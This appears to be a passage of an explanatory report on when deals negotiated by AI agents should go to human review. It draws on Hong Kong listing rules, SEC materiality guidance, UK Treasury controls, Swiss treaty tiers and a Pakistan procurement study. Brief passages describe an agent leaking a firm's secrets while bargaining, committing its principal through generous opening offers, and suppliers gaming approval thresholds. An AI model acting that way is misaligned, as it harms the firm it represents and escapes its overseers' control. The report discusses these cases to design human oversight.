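| Share transaction | An acquisition paid for at least partly in new shares, with every ratio under 5% | No, if they have already given general permission to issue the shares |
| Discloseable transaction | Any ratio from 5% to under 25% | No, but the company must announce the deal |
| Major transaction | Any ratio from 25% to under 100% for an acquisition, or under 75% for a disposal | Yes, though written approval from holders of more than half the shares is sometimes enough |
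| Very substantial disposal | Any ratio of 75% or more | Yes, at a general meeting |
| Very substantial acquisition | Any ratio of 100% or more | Yes, at a general meeting |
| Reverse takeover | A very substantial acquisition used to list a business by the back door | Yes, at a general meeting |

Suppose a listed food company wants to buy a noodle maker for HK$216 million. It will pay HK$120 million in cash and the rest in 48 million new shares worth HK$2 each.

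| Ratio | Noodle maker or payment | Food company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | HK$260 million | HK$2,000 million | 13% |
| Profits | HK$31 million | HK$100 million | 31% |
| Revenue | HK$180 million | HK$1,500 million | 12% |
| Consideration | HK$216 million | HK$1,200 million | 18% |
| Equity capital | 48 million shares | 600 million shares | 8% |

Four of the ratios would make this a discloseable transaction, which needs only an announcement, but the profits ratio of 31% makes it a major transaction, which shareholders must approve. They would have no vote if the exchange looked only at the price.

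Ratios can also be misleading. If the food company had a bad year and earned only HK$20 million, the profits ratio would jump to 155%, and the same purchase would count as a very substantial acquisition. A company can ask the exchange to disregard a ratio that gives an anomalous result, but it can't make that decision itself.

The exchange may soon relax these rules. Its July 2026 reforms mainly concerned new listings and left the continuing duties of listed companies for a later consultation, according to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026). In September it proposed easing the rules on large deals, including those on shareholder approval for most major acquisitions and sales, CNA's *Hong Kong proposes easier rules for deals, spin-offs* (2026) reported. The UK has already dropped shareholder votes on most large transactions.

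A firm that uses AI negotiators could borrow the method, for instance by dividing each deal's worst plausible loss by the firm's annual profit. It would have to choose its own classes, because Chapter 14 exempts revenue deals in the ordinary course of business. A supermarket's order for tinned tomatoes is exempt, however large, and firms are now handing such routine supply deals to AI agents. The limits would at least grow with the firm, whereas someone has to remember to update a fixed limit of $10,000. In a very large company, however, almost every deal looks negligible on its own, even if thousands of them add up to a significant amount. Hong Kong's exchange can treat related deals, or deals completed within twelve months, as one.

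### Materiality: when a small sum matters

Accountants face a similar problem when they must decide whether an error in a company's accounts is big enough to matter. Under their standard, materiality, an error matters if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would probably have judged differently without it.

Many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was normally immaterial. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complaining that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then dismissed them as too small to matter.

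The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives guidance to companies and auditors. In one example, a company's errors have overstated its profit by 4%. The staff concluded that the company may not assume the errors are immaterial just because they are below 5%. They accepted 5% as a first step but found no basis in law or accounting standards for relying on a percentage alone.

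Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but has overstated it by $200,000, or 2%. Its loan agreement requires a profit of at least $9.9 million. The true figure is $9.8 million, so the company has broken the agreement and the bank may be able to demand its money back.

The SEC staff lists breaking a loan agreement among the facts that can make a small error material. Similar facts can make a small deal important.

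| What the accounting error does | A small deal that raises a similar problem |
|---|---|
| Hides a missed profit forecast | A $2,000 sale, rushed through on the last day of the quarter, that lifts a team over its target |
| Breaks a loan agreement or other contract | A $3,000 order from a rival of a supplier to which the firm has promised all its business |
| Affects compliance with regulations | $500 of a chemical that the firm has no licence to store |
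| Increases managers' pay | A minor contract that triggers the purchasing manager's bonus |
| Conceals an unlawful transaction | A $1,000 "consulting fee" for an official's cousin |

A router could not detect any of these problems from the price, and could detect few of them from the contract itself. It would need access to the firm's other contracts to catch the $3,000 order.

The SEC's staff also warned against netting, or letting one error cancel another. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by a large amount, its profit may be correct, but its accounts are still misleading. A router that gives each deal a single score can have the same problem. A generous discount might earn enough points to offset a dangerous liability clause, although it would not reduce the loss if the firm had to pay under that clause. The router should check each serious risk separately before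 combining them into a score.

The staff also regarded deliberate errors as possible evidence of materiality, although intent alone doesn't make an error material. Managers are unlikely to adjust a number they think nobody cares about. Similarly, if a supplier offers 10% off in exchange for one seemingly unimportant sentence, it presumably thinks the sentence is worth more than the discount, so a person should find out why.

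The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal SEC rule. Even so, Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts, including the bulletin's architect, Lynn Turner, thought it had held up well at its 25th anniversary.

### Approval whatever the amount: the UK Treasury's rule

The UK government also escalates some spending based on its type rather than its amount. Departments can normally spend up to a set limit without consulting HM Treasury, but the limit is £0 for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework*. In April 2026, HM Treasury revised its handbook, *Managing Public Money*, to explain those three words more fully.

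Spending is novel if it is new for the organisation. The Ministry of Defence buys military equipment all the time, but the same purchase would be novel for the Department for Transport. Unusual financial arrangements are always novel.

Spending is repercussive if it could set a precedent or create pressure to spend elsewhere in the public sector. For example, if a department compensates one person, others may expect the same.

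Contentious spending includes anything with a significant legal risk or a high risk of fraud, and anything likely to distort a competitive market. Spending that appears to reward failure is also likely to be contentious. More generally, officials have to consider what Parliament and the public would expect.

The accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for an organisation's spending, must identify these cases and refer them to HM Treasury. Auditors can challenge that judgement later.

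Precedents could be especially expensive for a firm with an AI negotiator. Suppose a customer persuades the firm's agent to refund a $50 delivery charge that 20,000 other customers have also paid. If the same argument would work for all of them, about $1 million is at stake. A human salesperson may regard a single refund as a favour to one customer, but an AI agent may be dealing with all 20,000 and will probably respond to the same argument in much the same way.

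A program could check for some kinds of novelty by comparing a draft with the contracts the firm has already signed. Recognising a contentious deal is harder, because the program would have to predict how people outside the negotiation will react. HM Treasury treats substantial disagreement within government as a sign that spending is likely to be contentious. A firm could imitate this by having two different AI models classify each deal and sending the deal to a person whenever the models disagree. This would miss any deal that both models misclassify in the same way.

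HM Treasury has also turned some of these judgements into checklists. Under its August 2026 guidance, a department may settle a contract dispute with a supplier, up to its normal spending limit, if the case meets conditions such as these:

- the settlement is good value for money;
- lawyers put the government's chance of winning in court at 50% or less;
- a court would probably award each of the losses covered;
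- the payment is no more than the most likely court award;
- the settlement won't harm the government's position in other claims.

If the case fails any condition, the department must treat it as novel, contentious or repercussive and ask HM Treasury before committing itself. A program could check many of these conditions once a lawyer had supplied the estimates. But the last condition on the official list is that the case isn't novel, contentious or repercussive for some other reason, so someone still has to use judgement.

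For some out-of-court settlements, departments must obtain approval before negotiations begin, so that officials can agree an upper limit. HM Treasury is concerned that if officials negotiate without an approved mandate, ministers can be left unable to refuse the result without damaging the government's reputation. An AI agent could put its principal in the same position by making a generous opening offer. Where this is a risk, a person should set the limits before the agent starts negotiating.

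### Choosing between numbers and judgement

Numerical tests are predictable, so the parties can work out before they negotiate whether a deal will need human approval. But anyone who knows the threshold can aim just below it. A supplier that learns that a buyer's agent can close deals under $10,000 without human approval may quote $9,900 and recover its profit through an expensive renewal clause.

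Qualitative tests are harder to evade in this way, but people apply them inconsistently. When the US accounting standards board considered setting numerical guides to materiality, it had a study showing that auditors' judgements varied. According to the SEC bulletin, the board still rejected a general formula because it thought only people with all the facts could judge materiality properly. A router seldom has all the facts. Its data may not show that the firm is about to sell the division that needs the contract, or that the supplier is suing another part of the company.

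Managers more often have all the facts, but they also have their own interests. Someone who wants a deal to go through can usually find a reason why a large risk doesn't matter in this case. Having a person decide is therefore not enough if their bonus depends on the decision.

A sensible compromise is to let either kind of test move a deal to a higher tier but not to a lower one. If the agent believes a number makes the stakes look too high, it can make its case to a person who didn't negotiate the deal, much as a Hong Kong company has to ask the exchange to disregard a ratio.

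### Losses that fall on other people

The measures also differ in whose losses they count. Hong Kong's rules give the vote to the company's shareholders, and the SEC's staff consider what matters to investors. A department may need HM Treasury's consent even for a commitment that costs the department nothing, if it raises costs or reduces revenue elsewhere in government.

A private firm has less reason to look beyond its own losses. In the warehouse example, capping the firm's liability at $1 million cut its uninsured loss from $1.4 million to nothing. But the cap did not make a fire less likely or less destructive, so the $1.4 million would instead fall on the warehouse owner and perhaps on the other tenants, if they could not sue the firm directly. The owner agreed to the cap in return for $500 a year, but the other tenants had no part in the negotiation.

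A deal can even be cheap because it harms other people. Suppose an agent finds a contractor who will remove a factory's chemical waste for $3,000, half the usual price, because the contractor dumps it in a river. If the firm is never caught, it loses nothing, and a router that measures only the firm's stakes will rate this deal as lower-stakes than an honest one at $6,000.

A firm can deal with this by estimating two figures for each deal, its own worst plausible loss and the worst plausible loss to everyone else, and sending the deal to a person if either is too high. It shouldn't subtract its own gain from other people's losses, since they don't share in the gain. The firm also shouldn't be the only one to decide how much harm to others is too much, because a high limit saves its reviewers time while other people bear the harm. For serious risks such as pollution or the misuse of personal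 data, a regulator may have to set the limit.

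## Measuring whether a deal can be undone

Two deals for the same amount can need different levels of approval if one is easier to undo. Suppose an agent spends $30,000 on office chairs that turn out to be uncomfortable. If the seller accepts returns for 30 days, the firm can send them back for the cost of transport. If the agent had the firm's logo put on the chairs, the seller will probably refuse to take them back, and the firm may get a few thousand dollars for them second-hand.

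All three components of reversibility can change during a contract: the share of the effect that the firm can undo, the cost of undoing it and the time allowed. Suppose an agent signs a three-year software subscription at $3,000 a month, or $108,000 in total. The firm may leave at any time by giving two months' notice and paying $5,000. Installing a replacement in a hurry would cost another $12,000.

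| When the firm gives notice | Subscription payments it still avoids | Cost of leaving | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | $84,000 | $17,000 | $67,000 |
| After 18 months | $48,000 | $17,000 | $31,000 |
| After 30 months | $12,000 | $17,000 | None |

After 30 months, leaving would cost $5,000 more than it saved, so the firm would lose money by using its right to leave. A router should therefore estimate reversibility as of the date the firm is likely to discover a problem. If nobody will evaluate the software until a budget review in 18 months, the $67,000 is irrelevant.

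The answer also depends on which loss the firm wants to undo. The $8,000-a-year warehouse contract put $1.44 million at stake, mostly because of the firm's liability for a fire. If that contract let the firm leave with a month's notice, the firm could avoid most of the $40,000 in rent, but leaving after a fire would not cancel its liability for the damage. If a router marked the whole contract "reversible" because of the exit clause, that label would be wrong for about 97% of the amount at stake.

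### What common contract terms allow

| Term | What the firm can undo | Cost | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Future obligations | Any exit fee, payments during the notice period, finding a replacement | Usually the whole contract, after notice |
| Cooling-off right | Nearly everything | Often only return postage | Days or weeks |
| Exclusivity | Nothing until the promise ends, unless the contract provides an exit | Damages, if the firm breaks the promise | Set by the contract |
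| Transfer of intellectual property | Possibly everything, but only if the new owner agrees | Whatever the new owner asks | No fixed period |
| Disclosure of a secret | None of the other side's knowledge | Legal fees to restrict its use | None |

Termination for convenience is a right to end a contract without giving a reason. It normally applies only to the future, so a firm that ends a contract for advice this way stops buying but doesn't get back what it paid for bad advice last year.

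A cooling-off right also makes a deal reversible, because the buyer returns the goods and the seller returns the money. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without a reason, though not from purchases of custom-made goods. The directive doesn't protect businesses, so an AI agent buying for a company would have to negotiate a right that an agent shopping for a person in the EU can count on.

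An exclusivity promise can do harm that outlasts it. After three years of buying from only one supplier, a firm can shop around again, but by then a cheaper rival may have closed or sold its capacity to someone else. An agent can reduce this risk by negotiating a shorter promise or adding a clause that ends it if the supplier's price rises too far above the market.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect how hard an intellectual property deal is to undo. If a firm "assigns" the copyright in a design, the buyer owns it, and a buyer that has built a product around the design will charge a lot to give it back. If the firm "licenses" the design for two years, the buyer can use it for that period, but the firm still owns it. A router should probably require human approval for any deal that uses the word "assigns".

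If the other side misuses a secret, the firm may win damages and a court may forbid further use, but neither helps much once competitors know the secret. Approval of the final deal also can't protect secrets that the agent reveals while bargaining. If the agent mentions that the firm's factory will run out of steel on Friday, the supplier can raise its price at once. The firm can't take that information back, and there is not yet a deal for a router to examine. Limits on disclosure therefore have to apply to every message the agent sends.

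### The value of being able to leave

Irreversible choices deserve extra caution when the decision-maker will learn more later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of an authority that must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. The authority can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it can't bring the wilderness back after developing it. If the authority will later learn more about what each use is worth, comparing only the average benefits of the two uses favours development too much, because it leaves out the benefit of being able to act on the new information. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

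The argument applies even to an authority that cares only about the average result, not about risk. The same year, Claude Henry similarly concluded in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

A simple deal shows the size of the effect. Suppose it has a 60% chance of earning a firm $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $100,000. In thousands of dollars, if the deal binds the firm for good, its average value is

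0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

Now suppose the firm can leave for a fee of 10 once it knows the outcome. It keeps the deal if the outcome is good and pays the fee if it is bad, so the value is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) = 56

The right to leave is worth 36, the difference between the two values. All of it comes from the bad outcome, which has a 40% chance of happening and in which leaving saves the firm 90. The right to leave can also make a deal worth accepting when the firm should otherwise refuse it. If the two probabilities were swapped, the binding version would be worth −20 and the version with an exit would be worth 34.

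If the firm has no right to leave, it could try to wait before signing. Suppose waiting until the outcome is clear would reduce the possible gain from 100 to 90. The firm would then sign only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. That is much better than signing a binding deal now, at 20, but slightly worse than signing now with a right to leave, at 56, because the right to leave gives the firm most of the benefit of waiting without the delay.

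The same numbers can help a firm decide which deals a person should review. A perfect reviewer would reject every bad deal before the firm signs and approve every good one.

| | Value without review | Value with perfect review | What the reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding for good | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Exit for a fee of 10 | 56 | 60 | 4 |

Review adds ten times as much value to the binding deal as to the reversible one. Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer caught every bad deal but wrongly rejected a tenth of the good ones, the value with review would fall to 54. That is still far more than the 20 the firm would get from the binding deal without review, but less than the 56 it would get by letting the reversible deal close automatically and leaving if it went wrong.

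All of this assumes that the firm will learn the outcome. The authority in Arrow and Fisher's model learns more about the land whether it develops it or not. A firm often can't learn how reliable a supplier is without buying something from it. When it can't, it learns nothing by waiting, and a small trial order is the better way to keep its choices open.

### One-way and two-way doors

Managers know a simpler version of this idea from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who compared decisions to doors in his 2015 letter to shareholders. A one-way door is a decision that a company can't reverse, or can barely reverse, so it should decide slowly and after wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which the company can reverse if it dislikes the result, so an individual or small group with good judgement should make them quickly.

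Bezos's main complaint was that large organisations use the slow process for reversible and irreversible decisions alike, which makes them sluggish and afraid to experiment. He added in a footnote that the opposite mistake is harder to observe, because companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions go out of business before they grow large. The same survivorship bias could affect the lessons that firms draw from AI negotiators, since some of the successful firms that recommend fast automatic closing may only have been lucky.

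The door metaphor is a useful reminder but a poor rule for sorting deals. Its two categories can't capture gradual change, such as the software subscription that went from easy to leave to not worth leaving over 30 months. It also gives little indication of how much is at stake. A $12 sandwich is a one-way door once someone has eaten it, but the purchase is too small to need a manager's approval. Routing a deal requires an estimate of how much the firm would still lose after making the best use of its exit.

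Google DeepMind researchers have proposed reversibility as a criterion for AI agents in particular. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven characteristics to consider before handing a task to an AI or a person:

- complexity, meaning how difficult the task is;
- criticality, meaning how bad a failure would be;
- uncertainty about the situation or the chance of success;
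- duration;
- cost;
- the resources the task requires, such as tools and access to data;
- legal, ethical and operational constraints;
- verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result;
- reversibility, meaning how far someone can undo the effects;
- contextuality, meaning how much background information the task needs, and how sensitive that information is;
- subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of taste.

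Their examples of irreversible tasks are making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible. By this standard, every offer a negotiating agent sends is irreversible, because it is an outside email or something similar.

The examples look less clear-cut with the three components in mind. Someone who buys $10,000 of a heavily traded share can usually sell it a minute later and lose only a few dollars. The original trade stands, but the sale reverses nearly all of its effect. An email can't be unsent, but one asking when a warehouse opens does no harm, while one accepting an offer may bind the firm for years. Because both are emails, the router has to read the message to tell them apart.

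For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter "liability firebreaks", which are points where responsibility stops passing from one agent to the next. They also recommend a steeper "authority gradient", meaning a larger gap in authority between whoever assigns the task and whoever performs it. The term comes from aviation, and this second recommendation fits poorly with their own warning that a steep gradient can stop junior staff from voicing concerns and might likewise make an AI agent reluctant to challenge a request. For an irreversible deal, a firm would want its agent to have less power to commit the firm but more freedom to object.

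The list also helps explain when reversibility is worth having. A right to return a machine is valuable if the buyer can test it on the first day. A similar right is worth much less for open-ended research, because nobody may know for years whether the work was good. The paper treats verifiability and reversibility as separate characteristics, but a router should consider them together, because a firm won't know to reverse a deal if it can't tell that something is wrong.

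Tomašev and colleagues would also let tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration skip their procedures, because the checks could cost more than the task is worth. They don't require these tasks to be reversible. Telling a supplier the highest price the firm would pay can't be undone, but it takes one second and is certain to succeed, so only an accurate criticality rating would stop it from going through unchecked.

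Their proposal does account for the other party, since contracts would include compensation for cancelled tasks and allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. Without such terms, a deal that one side can easily undo can leave the other with a loss. If a firm cancels an order for 5,000 boxes with its name on them, it saves its money, but the printer is left with boxes it probably can't sell to anyone else.

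### How Switzerland ranks treaties

The Swiss constitution includes a reversibility test for treaties. It sorts them into tiers, and a treaty the country could never leave can go to a popular vote even if it costs nothing.

| Who approves | Which treaties | Majority needed in a popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Council (the government) alone | Those that a law or another treaty allows it to conclude, including treaties of limited scope | No vote |
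| Parliament | All others | No vote |
| Parliament, then the people if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request a vote within 100 days | Treaties of unlimited duration with no right to terminate; accession to an international organisation; treaties that contain important legislative provisions or require new federal laws | Voters |
| Parliament, then the people in every case | Accession to an organisation for collective security or to a supranational community | Voters and cantons |

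The cantons are Switzerland's 26 member states. An optional referendum is a vote held only on request, while a mandatory referendum is always held.

Article 166 of the Swiss constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999) makes parliamentary approval the default for treaties. The government needs a specific legal basis to conclude a treaty alone, and an AI agent's deal should likewise need a positive reason to close automatically. The *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) lets the government conclude treaties of limited scope alone, such as those on technical administrative matters that mainly concern the authorities. But the act excludes any treaty that costs more than 5 million francs as a one-off or 2 million francs a year, intrudes on matters reserved for the cantons, or meets one of the conditions for an optional referendum.

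Under the Government and Administration Organisation Act, the government may delegate its power to conclude treaties to a department or, for treaties of limited scope, to a federal office. It must send parliament an annual report on the treaties that all these bodies have concluded, changed or left. Parliament can therefore see how the government is using the lowest tier, but it learns of a bad treaty only after the fact.

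The reversibility test comes from Article 141 of the Swiss federal constitution (*Bundesverfassung*). Under this test, treaties that "are of unlimited duration and may not be terminated" can face a referendum. Both conditions must hold, so a treaty with no end date is exempt if Switzerland can leave by giving notice. Read literally, the test also exempts a treaty that binds the country for 99 years with no way out, because 99 years is a limited duration. Such a treaty could still face a referendum for another reason, for example if it requires new federal laws.

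An official can apply the test by reading the treaty's final clauses, but it covers only the legal right to leave, not the consequences of leaving. Those consequences can be large, as in the first package of agreements between Switzerland and the EU, signed in 1999. Switzerland may end any of the seven agreements with six months' notice, but under what the Swiss call the guillotine clause, ending one ends all seven. If Switzerland left the agreement on free movement to restrict immigration, it would also lose the ones on air transport, farm trade and product standards.

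### The dispute over the Swiss–EU package

Swiss politicians have spent much of 2026 arguing about which tier a new package of EU agreements belongs in. The package, Bilaterals III, would update Switzerland's access to parts of the EU's single market and commit the country to adopting relevant new EU rules as they appear (dynamic alignment). Negotiators settled the substance in December 2024, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026).

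The type of referendum could decide the result. An optional referendum requires only a majority of voters nationwide. A mandatory one also requires a majority of cantons, and past votes suggest that winning most cantons takes about 55% of the national vote (Corriere del Ticino, *Bilaterali III, serve la doppia maggioranza*, 2026).

The government wants an optional referendum. The Federal Council's *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026) argues that the constitution prescribes an optional referendum rather than a mandatory one because the package contains important legislation but doesn't make Switzerland join a supranational community. In 1920, 1972 and 1992, Parliament imposed a mandatory referendum on a treaty even though the constitution didn't require one. The government accepts that this is possible in exceptional cases, where a treaty affects the constitutional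 order or fundamentally changes foreign policy, but says this package does neither.

Part of the government's case is about reversibility. Switzerland would have to approve each new EU rule separately, and voters could reject one in a referendum. If an arbitral tribunal then found that Switzerland had broken the agreement, the EU could take "proportionate compensatory measures", but the rule would not become part of the agreement. The consequences are harsher under Switzerland's existing Schengen and Dublin agreements on border-free travel and asylum. The Federal Council's *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026) points out that refusing a rule under those agreements automatically ends Switzerland's participation after a certain period. Parliament nevertheless made those agreements subject only to an optional referendum.

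This is a reasonable argument from precedent, but a right to refuse is less valuable when each refusal may bring countermeasures. Supporters of the double majority also emphasise the package's importance more than the difficulty of leaving it. Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords* reported that a committee of the lower house considered a double majority justified by the package's "importance and constitutional nature". In terms of tiered approval, one side points to reversibility and the other to stakes, and the constitution has no rule for combining the two.

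Parliament is divided. On 30 September 2026, the upper house, which represents the cantons, rejected the optional referendum by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions. Corriere del Ticino reports that the chamber then approved two routes to a double majority. The first was an exceptional mandatory referendum like the three earlier ones. The second, approved by 23 votes to 18, was a temporary provision in the constitution, because any constitutional amendment needs a double majority. The government objects that the second route has never been used before and could set a precedent for future treaties.

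In November, the lower house's committee on political institutions voted 14–11 for a mandatory referendum. Two days later, its foreign affairs committee announced a 15–10 vote for an optional one. According to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026), the lower house set aside six days to debate the agreements during its session from 30 November to 18 December. In early December, it was still undecided whether the referendum would be mandatory or optional.

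The arguments are legal, but the participants also know which rule would help their side. Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025) reports that foreign minister Ignazio Cassis acknowledged that tactical considerations played a role in the government's discussions, because the package might fail to win a double majority. A manager who wants a deal to go through has the same reason to call it easy to reverse.

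A more specific rule would leave less room for this. Le News' *Swiss government rejects bid to force mandatory referendum on EU accords* (2025) reports that the government opposes a popular initiative that would require a mandatory referendum for every treaty involving dynamic adoption of foreign law. But the initiative's backers drafted the rule with this package in mind, so it would shift the dispute rather than settle it neutrally. A firm can more easily avoid this problem by setting the tier for each type of deal before its agent starts negotiating, when nobody has a particular deal to defend.

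### When a right to leave gives little protection

In the example with the fee of 10, the firm always discovered a bad outcome in time. If the firm discovers it in time only with probability q, the right to leave is worth 36q instead of 36. If q is one half, the right is worth 18 and the whole deal is worth 38. A perfect reviewer would then add 22 instead of 4, which makes the case for human approval much stronger.

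The value of q can be very low. Suppose a firm is equally likely to discover a problem at any time during a year, but can leave only in the first month. It has a one in twelve chance of discovering the problem in time, so the right to leave is worth 3. If the agent paid an extra 15 for the exit clause, the firm lost 12. In Anthropic's office market, the people represented by the weaker AI model never noticed that they got worse prices, so q may be close to zero for that kind of loss.

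A firm can raise q by checking each purchase before the deadline for leaving the contract. A program could record that deadline and, a week before it, compare the deliveries with the order. This would catch missing boxes and late shipments, but not bad prices.

The router also needs to know who holds the right. Suppose every dollar the firm gains from the deal is a dollar the supplier loses, and either side can leave for a fee of 10, payable to the other. The supplier will leave whenever the firm would have gained 100, and the firm will leave whenever it would have lost 100. The deal is then worth

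0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

to the firm, compared with 56 if only the firm could leave. Most deals benefit both sides, so the supplier would usually have less reason to go. But a clause that lets "either party" leave on 30 days' notice may expose a factory to losing its only source of a part, and a router that searched for the word "terminate" would count it as a protection.

Some ways of undoing a deal depend on the other side being able to pay. A right to a full refund is worth little or nothing if the seller has gone bankrupt, and bankruptcy is more likely if the goods were bad and other customers want refunds too. For a large prepayment, the firm could have a bank or another third party hold the money until the return period ends.

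Deals can also be hard to undo as a group even when each is easy to cancel on its own. A firm might be able to cancel any one of its 30 monthly subscriptions from a supplier, yet need a year to leave that supplier once its staff and records depend on all of them.

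## Where to put the boundary between tiers

Once a firm knows a deal's stakes and how much of a loss it could undo, it still has to decide whether a person should review the deal. That depends on what a review costs and how often reviewers catch bad deals.

### A rule for one deal

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the deal is bad;
- L, the loss if it is;
- s, the share of that loss the firm can't recover;
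- q, the chance that a reviewer catches a bad deal;
- c, the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, the firm loses p·s·L on average. A reviewer prevents a fraction q of that loss, so the review is worth its cost if

q·p·s·L > c

Dividing both sides by q·p·s gives the threshold, the loss above which a person should look at the deal:

L* = c / (q·p·s)

Suppose a review costs $100, 2% of deals are bad and the reviewer catches half of those. If the firm can't recover any of the loss from a bad deal, the threshold is 100 / (0.5 × 0.02 × 1), or $10,000. If it can recover 90%, s falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to $100,000. The table shows how other changes affect the threshold when a review still costs $100.

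| Situation | q | p | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recoverable | 0.5 | 2% | 1 | $10,000 |
| 90% recoverable | 0.5 | 2% | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| 90% recoverable, but only if the firm notices the problem in time, which happens half the time | 0.5 | 2% | 0.55 | $18,200 |
| Old supplier, standard terms | 0.5 | 0.2% | 1 | $100,000 |
| New supplier, using its own contract | 0.5 | 10% | 1 | $2,000 |
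| Weak reviewer | 0.136 | 2% | 1 | $36,800 |

If the firm uses an exit clause too late half the time, the clause raises the threshold to only $18,200 instead of $100,000. The thresholds in the two supplier rows differ by a factor of 50, so a firm with a single limit for all its deals will review too many orders from old suppliers, too few from new ones, or both.

L is the possible loss, not the price. The warehouse contract with unlimited liability had an expected loss of $3,500. A reviewer would save half of that, $1,750, and a review costs $100, so a person should clearly read the contract. But the rule treats a loss of $1.4 million as 140 times as bad as a loss of $10,000. If the larger loss would bankrupt the firm, it is more than 140 times as bad, and the threshold should be lower.

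### Weak reviewers

Human reviewers can catch far fewer than half of bad deals, and one measured rate is 13.6%. At that rate, the threshold for review rises to about $36,800, so some deals are no longer worth reviewing. For example, a $30,000 deal with nothing recoverable has an expected loss of $600. Review would reduce that loss by $82 but cost $100.

But a reviewer who caught half of the bad deals would save $300 on the same deal, so a firm that simply raises its threshold gives up a net gain of $200. The firm loses more on deals that stay in the human tier. A million-dollar deal has an expected loss of $20,000. The weak reviewer reduces that to $17,280 and the better one to $10,000. For a firm with ten such deals a month, the monthly difference is about $73,000, and changing the threshold would not recover any of it.

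The firm could therefore afford to pay much more for good reviews. Even if each review cost $300, a reviewer who catches half of the bad deals would give a threshold of $30,000, which is lower than the weak reviewer's. The extra money might buy a list of recent market prices, or enough time to read the whole contract.

### Two things the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject good deals. Suppose a good deal earns the firm 10% of the amount it could lose on a bad one. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good deals, the $10,000 threshold for review rises to about $12,400, and at 10% it rises to $500,000. At 11%, no deal is large enough to justify a review, because the gains lost to wrong rejections grow with the size of the deal and always exceed the losses prevented.

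The rule also assumes that review doesn't affect how many bad deals people propose. Suppliers who know that nobody reads contracts below a limit may slip more bad clauses into them. Suppose 4% of unreviewed deals are bad but only 2% of reviewed ones, and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones. The firm then loses 4% of L on average without review and 1% with it. Review saves three times as much as before, so the threshold falls from $10,000 to about $3,300.

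So under plausible guesses about these two effects, the threshold can fall anywhere from $3,300 to $500,000 or higher. Governments have moved similar boundaries for human buyers, and economists have measured the results.

### Fewer approvals in Pakistan

In Punjab, Pakistan, each government office has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. Before the officer can pay, the local branch of the Accountant General, a federal agency, has to approve the paperwork, and it can delay a purchase by asking for more documents. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when officers depend less on this approval.

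They assigned offices at random to four groups, and 587 offices took part. In the autonomy group, officers could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and for other purchases monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in a second group competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group had both changes, and the fourth had neither. The researchers recorded over 21,000 purchases of 25 simple goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, in enough detail to compare prices for the same item.

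Autonomy lowered prices by 8–9% without changing what the offices bought. Bonuses alone lowered them by about 3%, which could be due to chance. If anything, prices also fell for the most overpriced purchases, which should have become more expensive if autonomy had mainly helped corrupt officers.

The gain came from offices with slow monitors. Budgets in Punjab lapse at the end of June, so a monitor who leaves many approvals until then is either inefficient or using the deadline to pressure officers. Autonomy cut prices by about 13% where monitors approved more than 22% of purchases in June, and had no effect where they approved fewer. Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect.

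Their explanation is that a monitor can have bad motives too, which they illustrate with made-up prices for an item that an honest, diligent officer could buy for 100.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor saves 10 when the officer is bad and nothing when the officer is good. A bad monitor, who may want a bribe or just be slow, adds 35 to a good officer's price and 15 to a bad officer's. If half of the officers are bad, the average price without monitors is 111.5. Monitors lower that average only if fewer than one in six of them are bad.

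The Punjab monitors also checked paperwork rather than price. Officers were much more likely to say that incomplete paperwork would seriously hurt their careers than to say that overpaying would. In terms of the rule, the review was burdensome and probably had a low chance of catching overpayment. A firm would make the same mistake if it had a manager confirm that an AI agent had filled in every field without checking whether the price was good.

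Auditors in the experiment could still examine the cash purchases after the end of the year, when they could no longer block them. The purchases were also small and standard, so the results are little help in deciding whether an agent should close a million-dollar contract alone.

### Choosing who may bid in Italy and Hungary

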